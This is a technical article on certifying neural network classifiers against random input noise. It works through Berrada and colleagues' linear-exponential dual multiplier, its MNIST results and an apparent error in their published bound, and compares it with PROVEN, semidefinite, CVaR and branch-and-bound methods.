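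Zero-mean noise $\omega$ that stays between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has thin tails, in the sense that it is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = \epsilon$. The function $e^{t\omega}$ is convex in $\omega$, so on this interval it never rises above the straight line through its end points. Because $\omega$ has mean zero, the average of $e^{t\omega}$ is at most the line's value at 0, which is $(e^{t\epsilon} + e^{-t\epsilon})/2$, and this never exceeds $e^{t^2\epsilon^2/2}$. This result is Hoeffding's lemma, the main step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality.

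Together with independence, the tail condition limits every weighted sum $S = \sum_j a_j \omega_j$:

$$\mathbb{P}(S \ge s) \le \exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2 \|a\|^2}\right)$$

The proof uses the function $e^{t(S-s)}$, which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever $S \ge s$, so its average is at least the probability that $S \ge s$. Because the noise is independent across pixels, this average is a product with one factor per pixel, and the tail condition bounds each factor. Choosing the $t$ that minimizes the resulting bound gives the formula.

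Suppose a neuron adds up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image with weights of 1, and the noise on each pixel is at most 0.04. In the worst case the noise moves the sum by 31.4, and a verifier that uses only the range of the noise has to allow for this. With $\sigma = 0.04$, however, the formula gives a probability below 0.005% that the noise raises the sum by 5 or more.

### What different multipliers can use

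The same sum shows how much the bound from each kind of multiplier improves when more is known about the noise. Let $c(S)$ be 1 if $S \ge 5$ and 0 otherwise, so the average of $c(S)$ is the probability that the sum rises by at least 5. For any multiplier $\lambda$, the dual bound is the maximum of $c(S) - \lambda(S)$ over $S$, plus the largest average of $\lambda(S)$ over the family of noise distributions. The table gives the best bound for each kind of multiplier.

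| Multiplier | Facts about the noise in the bound | Bound on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% |
| Linear | mean and range | 86% |
| Quadratic | mean and variance of the sum | 4.8% |
| Exponential, $\sigma = 0.04$ | average of the exponential | 0.005% |
| Exponential, $\sigma = 0.1$ | average of the exponential | 20% |

The average of a linear multiplier depends only on the mean of the noise, so its bound is the same whether or not the pixels are independent. That bound, 86%, is exact for noise that raises all pixels together by 0.0064 most of the time and lowers them all by 0.04 otherwise. This noise has mean zero and stays within the range, but it is not independent across pixels.

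A quadratic multiplier benefits from independence between pixels because their variances then add up. But it would need 13 million coefficients for the first layer of the network that Berrada and colleagues tested. An exponential term needs only one extra number per neuron and one more for the layer, and the definition of the noise family directly limits the term's average.

### The linear-exponential multiplier

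The first layer computes $x = w(\mu + \omega) + b$. Berrada and colleagues give it the multiplier

$$\lambda_1(x) = \alpha^T x + \exp(\gamma^T x + \kappa)$$

and use linear multipliers for all later layers. Algorithm 1 adjusts $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ along with the other coefficients. Their Proposition 1 bounds the two inner problems that contain $\lambda_1$.

The input problem asks for the largest average of $\lambda_1(x)$ over the family. The linear term has the average $\alpha^T(w\mu + b)$ under every member, because the noise has mean zero. The exponent splits into a constant, $\gamma^T(w\mu + b) + \kappa$, and a weighted sum of the noise with coefficients $w^T\gamma$. Independence and the tail condition then give

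$$\max_{p_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0} \mathbb{E}[\lambda_1(x)] \le \alpha^T (w\mu + b) + \exp\left(\gamma^T w\mu + \gamma^T b + \kappa + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w^T\gamma\|^2\right)$$

The published formula lacks the term $\gamma^T w \mu$ in the exponent. For a single pixel with $\mu = 1$, $w = 1$, $b = 0$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\kappa = 0$, the average of $e^{2x}$ is at least $e^2 \approx 7.39$. With $\sigma = 0.04$, the correct bound is 7.41, but the published formula gives 1.003. Adjusting $\kappa$ cannot correct the error, because $\kappa$ also appears in the next inner problem. The reported guarantees are sound only if the code includes the missing term.

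If the second layer has weights $w_2$, biases $b_2$ and the multiplier $\beta^T x$, its inner problem is

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}_1} \left[\beta^T(w_2\, s(x) + b_2) - \alpha^T x - \exp(\gamma^T x + \kappa)\right]$$

Activations far in the direction of $\gamma$ now incur a huge penalty, but they add little to the average in the input problem because the noise almost never produces them. The verifier can thus nearly exclude activations that are possible but extremely unlikely.

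The exponential links all the neurons, so the verifier can no longer maximise over each one separately. A tangent solves this. For every $\zeta > 0$, the function $e^t$ lies above the line $\zeta(1 + t - \log\zeta)$, which touches it at $t = \log \zeta$. Replacing the exponential with this line gives an upper bound that splits by neuron:

$$\zeta(\log\zeta - 1 - \kappa) + \beta^T b_2 + \sum_i \max_{l_i \le x_i \le u_i} \left[(w_2^T\beta)_i\, s(x_i) - (\alpha_i + \zeta\gamma_i)\, x_i\right]$$

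Any $\zeta$ gives a valid bound, and the expression is convex in $\zeta$, so a one-dimensional search finds the best tangent. The version in the paper's appendix also searches over a vector, which cannot improve the bound, and it omits the constant $\beta^T b_2$ in the last steps of the proof.

### The MNIST experiment

Berrada and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST classifier with 9,972 neurons, which they built and trained like the deterministic networks in their out-of-distribution tests. The noise on each pixel was at most 0.04, and $\sigma$ was 0.1. The search ran for 100,000 steps on two to four processor cores.

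The table gives the guaranteed AUC, a proved lower bound on how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar noisy ones. The baseline and the linear multipliers use less information about the noise.

| Method | Facts about the noise that it uses | Guaranteed AUC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | range | 5.4% | 228 s |
| Linear multipliers | range and mean | 5.6% | 228 + 662 s |
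| Linear-exponential multiplier | range, mean, independence and tails | 23.2% | 228 + 761 s |

The exponential term quadrupled the guarantee and added only about 100 seconds to the search. The guarantee of 23.2% is still far below the 50% that random scores would give.

Berrada and colleagues do not estimate the true AUC, but it is probably much higher than the certified one. On a network of the same design, a deliberate attack with a radius of 0.03 left the AUC at 86%, and random noise of similar size is unlikely to do more damage. Part of the gap may arise because the method uses only one exponential, which captures the noise in a single direction $\gamma$. The later layers have only linear multipliers, and the activation bounds assume the worst noise within the range.

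### Which assumption produced the gain?

Berrada and colleagues attribute the improvement to using the noise distribution and not only its range. But the tail condition probably did not exclude any zero-mean noise within that range. By Hoeffding's lemma, all zero-mean noise between −0.04 and 0.04 satisfies the condition with $\sigma = 0.04$, and therefore also with $\sigma = 0.1$. The family in the experiment would then consist of all independent, zero-mean noise within the range, and an engineer would not need to know anything about its tails.

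This assumes that both numbers use the same units, but the paper does not say whether they do. Some programs divide MNIST pixels by their standard deviation of about 0.31. If $\sigma$ applied to the rescaled pixels and the range to the original ones, the range would be ±0.13 after rescaling, and the condition would exclude some noise.

If the units are the same, the gain must come from independence, since the linear multipliers already used the range and the mean. Using $\sigma = 0.1$ then made the certificate weaker than necessary. The noise enters the input problem through $\sigma^2$, which is 6.25 times as large for 0.1 as for 0.04. In the sum-of-pixels example, this raises the bound from 0.005% to 20%. Berrada and colleagues could have used 0.04 without any further assumption or computation, and the guaranteed AUC would probably have been higher.

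Independence is therefore the assumption an engineer most needs to check. A change in lighting shifts all pixels together, and if each shifts by 0.04, the sum in the example moves by the full 31.4. The certificate with the exponential does not cover such noise. The certificate with linear multipliers covers it if the shift averages zero, but guarantees only 5.6%.

The zero-mean condition can also fail in practice. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black (value 0), so noise with mean zero must sometimes make them negative. If the camera or the software clips negative values to 0, the remaining noise can only brighten these pixels, so its mean is positive.

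### Linear bounds and random noise

Berrada and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier verification method for this setting. They also described two earlier approaches as special cases with a single noise distribution. But both cover families of distributions, although they answer a different question.

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, started from verifiers such as CROWN, which find a linear function $a^T x + d$ that lies below the right label's lead over a rival for every input within $\epsilon$ of an image $x_0$. Let $m$ be the value of this function at $x_0$. A worst-case certificate requires $m$ to exceed $\epsilon \sum_j |a_j|$. For random noise, the tail bound for weighted sums gives

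$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the right label stays ahead of the rival}) \ge 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\epsilon^2\|a\|^2}\right)$$

This holds for any independent noise that is symmetric around zero and stays within $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. The formula uses $\epsilon$ in place of $\sigma$, as Hoeffding's lemma allows.

If all 784 coefficients are equal, a worst-case guarantee requires an $m$ of $28\,\epsilon\|a\|$, but one that holds with 99.99% probability requires only $4.3\,\epsilon\|a\|$. The gains in the experiments were smaller. The certified radius rose from 0.032 to 0.056 on an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, and from 0.0023 to 0.0026 on a CIFAR network with five layers of 2,048 neurons.

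This happens because the linear function becomes looser as $\epsilon$ grows. At some radius, $m$ falls below zero even though the network classifies the clean image correctly, and averaging over the noise then cannot help. On the CIFAR network, lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the certified radius only from 0.00264 to 0.00265.

The results for Gaussian noise are approximations because the linear function is valid only within $\epsilon$. Weng and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to at least three standard deviations. At exactly three, the noise on all 784 independent pixels of an MNIST image stays within $\epsilon$ in only 12% of draws, and the noise on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image does so in 0.025%.

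In the conference version of *PROVEN*, Weng et al. (2019) reported certificates around 1.8 times those of CROWN and 3.5 times those of CNN-Cert, a verifier for convolutional networks. They also list sub-Gaussian distributions with bounded support among the kinds of noise *PROVEN* handles, which is close to the family Berrada and colleagues chose.

One can convert *PROVEN*'s bound on the probability that a label stays ahead into a bound on the label's average confidence. Suppose that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a given label's logit exceeds each of its nine rivals by at most 0.5. The confidence in that label is then at most 0.155 in those cases and at most 1 in the others, so its average is at most $0.155 + \delta$. Berrada and colleagues did not include such a bound in the MNIST experiment, though it would have been a natural baseline because it also uses independence.

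### Noise with a known mean and covariance

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, assumed only that the engineer knows the noise's mean and covariance. For $n$ inputs with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, Chebyshev's inequality shows that every such distribution puts a probability of at least $p$ on the ellipsoid

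$$(x - \mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu) \le \frac{n}{1 - p}$$

If the network maps the whole ellipsoid into a safe region, its output is safe with probability at least $p$. Fazlyab and colleagues check this with a semidefinite program. The program describes each ReLU by the same quadratic conditions as the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues, and adds conditions that link pairs of neurons. For Gaussian noise, they use a smaller ellipsoid.

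This approach treats the ellipsoid as a worst-case set, which loses most of the benefit of randomness when there are many inputs. If 784 pixels have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, the ellipsoid that contains 95% of the probability has a radius of about 29 standard deviations, because a typical draw of 784 values is 28 standard deviations from the mean. The sum of the pixels can rise by 32.7 within this ellipsoid, slightly more than the worst case of 31.4 for noise limited to ±0.04 per pixel. Without the Gaussian assumption, the radius is 125 standard deviations. Fazlyab and colleagues tested their method on networks with two inputs, where the ellipsoids are much smaller.

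Their method is also the starting point for later work on families of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) considers all distributions with a fixed mean and covariance and bounds the worst-case conditional value at risk. If the average violation over the worst 5% of outcomes is at most zero for the worst distribution, the probability of a violation is at most 5% for every distribution in the family. The conditions are still semidefinite programs, and Kishida applied them to classification and to control systems that contain a neural network.

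Neither Kishida's family of noise distributions nor that of Berrada and colleagues contains the other. Kishida's allows unbounded noise with dependent pixels, but the engineer has to know the covariance. Berrada and colleagues require noise that is independent across pixels and limited in range, but each pixel's variance can be anything the range allows.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Other methods consider one known distribution and divide the problem into cases to get tighter bounds. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks whether a property holds with probability at least $\eta$. It picks a ReLU that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately. The ReLU is linear in each case, which tightens the linear bounds on the rest of the network. For each case, the method computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the input falls into it and the property holds.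 Summing these over all cases bounds the total probability that the property holds. The method keeps splitting the case with the widest gap between its bounds until the total bounds show whether this probability is at least $\eta$.

Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the bounds are exact, so the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks if it can compute the probabilities exactly. In practice, Wang and Tsiotras estimate these probabilities from random samples, and nearly all of their results have a statistical confidence above 99.99%.

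The table shows the share of problems that BaB-prob, *PROVEN* and PV each decided within 120 seconds, with $\eta = 0.95$ and Gaussian noise. PV, a method by Boetius, Leue and Sutter, divides the input range instead of the ReLUs. For BaB-prob, the table gives the better of the two versions tested.

| Network | Inputs | *PROVEN* | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten hidden layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
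| CIFAR-10, ten hidden layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 networks from the 2025 verification competition | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |

Dividing the input range works best when a network has few inputs, and dividing the ReLUs works best when it has many. The noise in these tests was very weak. On MNIST, it fell within a ball of radius 0.02 with 99.7% probability. If the ball is Euclidean, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel, a sixth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

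*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also divides the input range, but it chooses the cuts by sampling inputs near the border between safe and unsafe behaviour and fitting a regression tree to them. The resulting boxes follow this border. CROWN then tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and one minus the total for the boxes proved unsafe is an upper bound. The probability of a box under Gaussian noise has an exact formula, so these bounds do not depend on sampling error.

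On nine ACAS Xu networks, the two bounds were 0.015 to 0.076 apart after 47 to 386 seconds. Basic branch and bound, which halves the longest side of each box, did not finish in two hours. On a controller for landing a rocket, which has nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, leaving almost two thirds of the probability undecided in one case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image once would produce about $10^{236}$ boxes.

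### One distribution or a whole family

The next table compares the kinds of noise that these methods cover, what they bound, and the largest networks in their experiments.

| Method | Noise | Quantity that it bounds | Largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | any independent, zero-mean noise within a range, with sub-Gaussian tails | average confidence | 9,972 neurons, 784 inputs |
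| Weng and colleagues | any independent, symmetric noise within a range | probability that a label stays ahead | about 10,000 neurons, 3,072 inputs |
| Fazlyab and colleagues | any noise with a given mean and covariance | probability of a safe output | 50 hidden neurons, 2 inputs |
| Wang and Tsiotras | one known distribution | probability that a property holds | fully connected: ten hidden layers of 1,024, 3,072 inputs |
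| Li and colleagues | one known Gaussian | probability of a safe output | 6 layers of 50, 5 inputs |

For a single known distribution, sampling is a strong alternative to formal verification. If a property holds in 99% of 2,900 random runs of the network, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99.99% confidence that its true probability is above 95%. This works for a network of any size. BaB-prob also gives a statistical guarantee in practice, so it has little advantage over direct sampling here. The bounds of Li and colleagues hold with certainty, but only for networks with very few inputs.

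Sampling cannot certify a whole family of noise distributions, because each member would need its own sample. If the noise only has to be independent across pixels, with mean zero and a limited range, some worst-case member of the family gives each pixel at most two possible noise values. This is because the average confidence is linear in each pixel's noise distribution when the others stay fixed. A verifier would still have to find the worst pair of values for each of 784 pixels, and the average confidence can have many local maxima over these 1,568 numbers. An optimiser can find bad members of the family and estimate their effect by sampling, but ruling out a worse one requires a proof.
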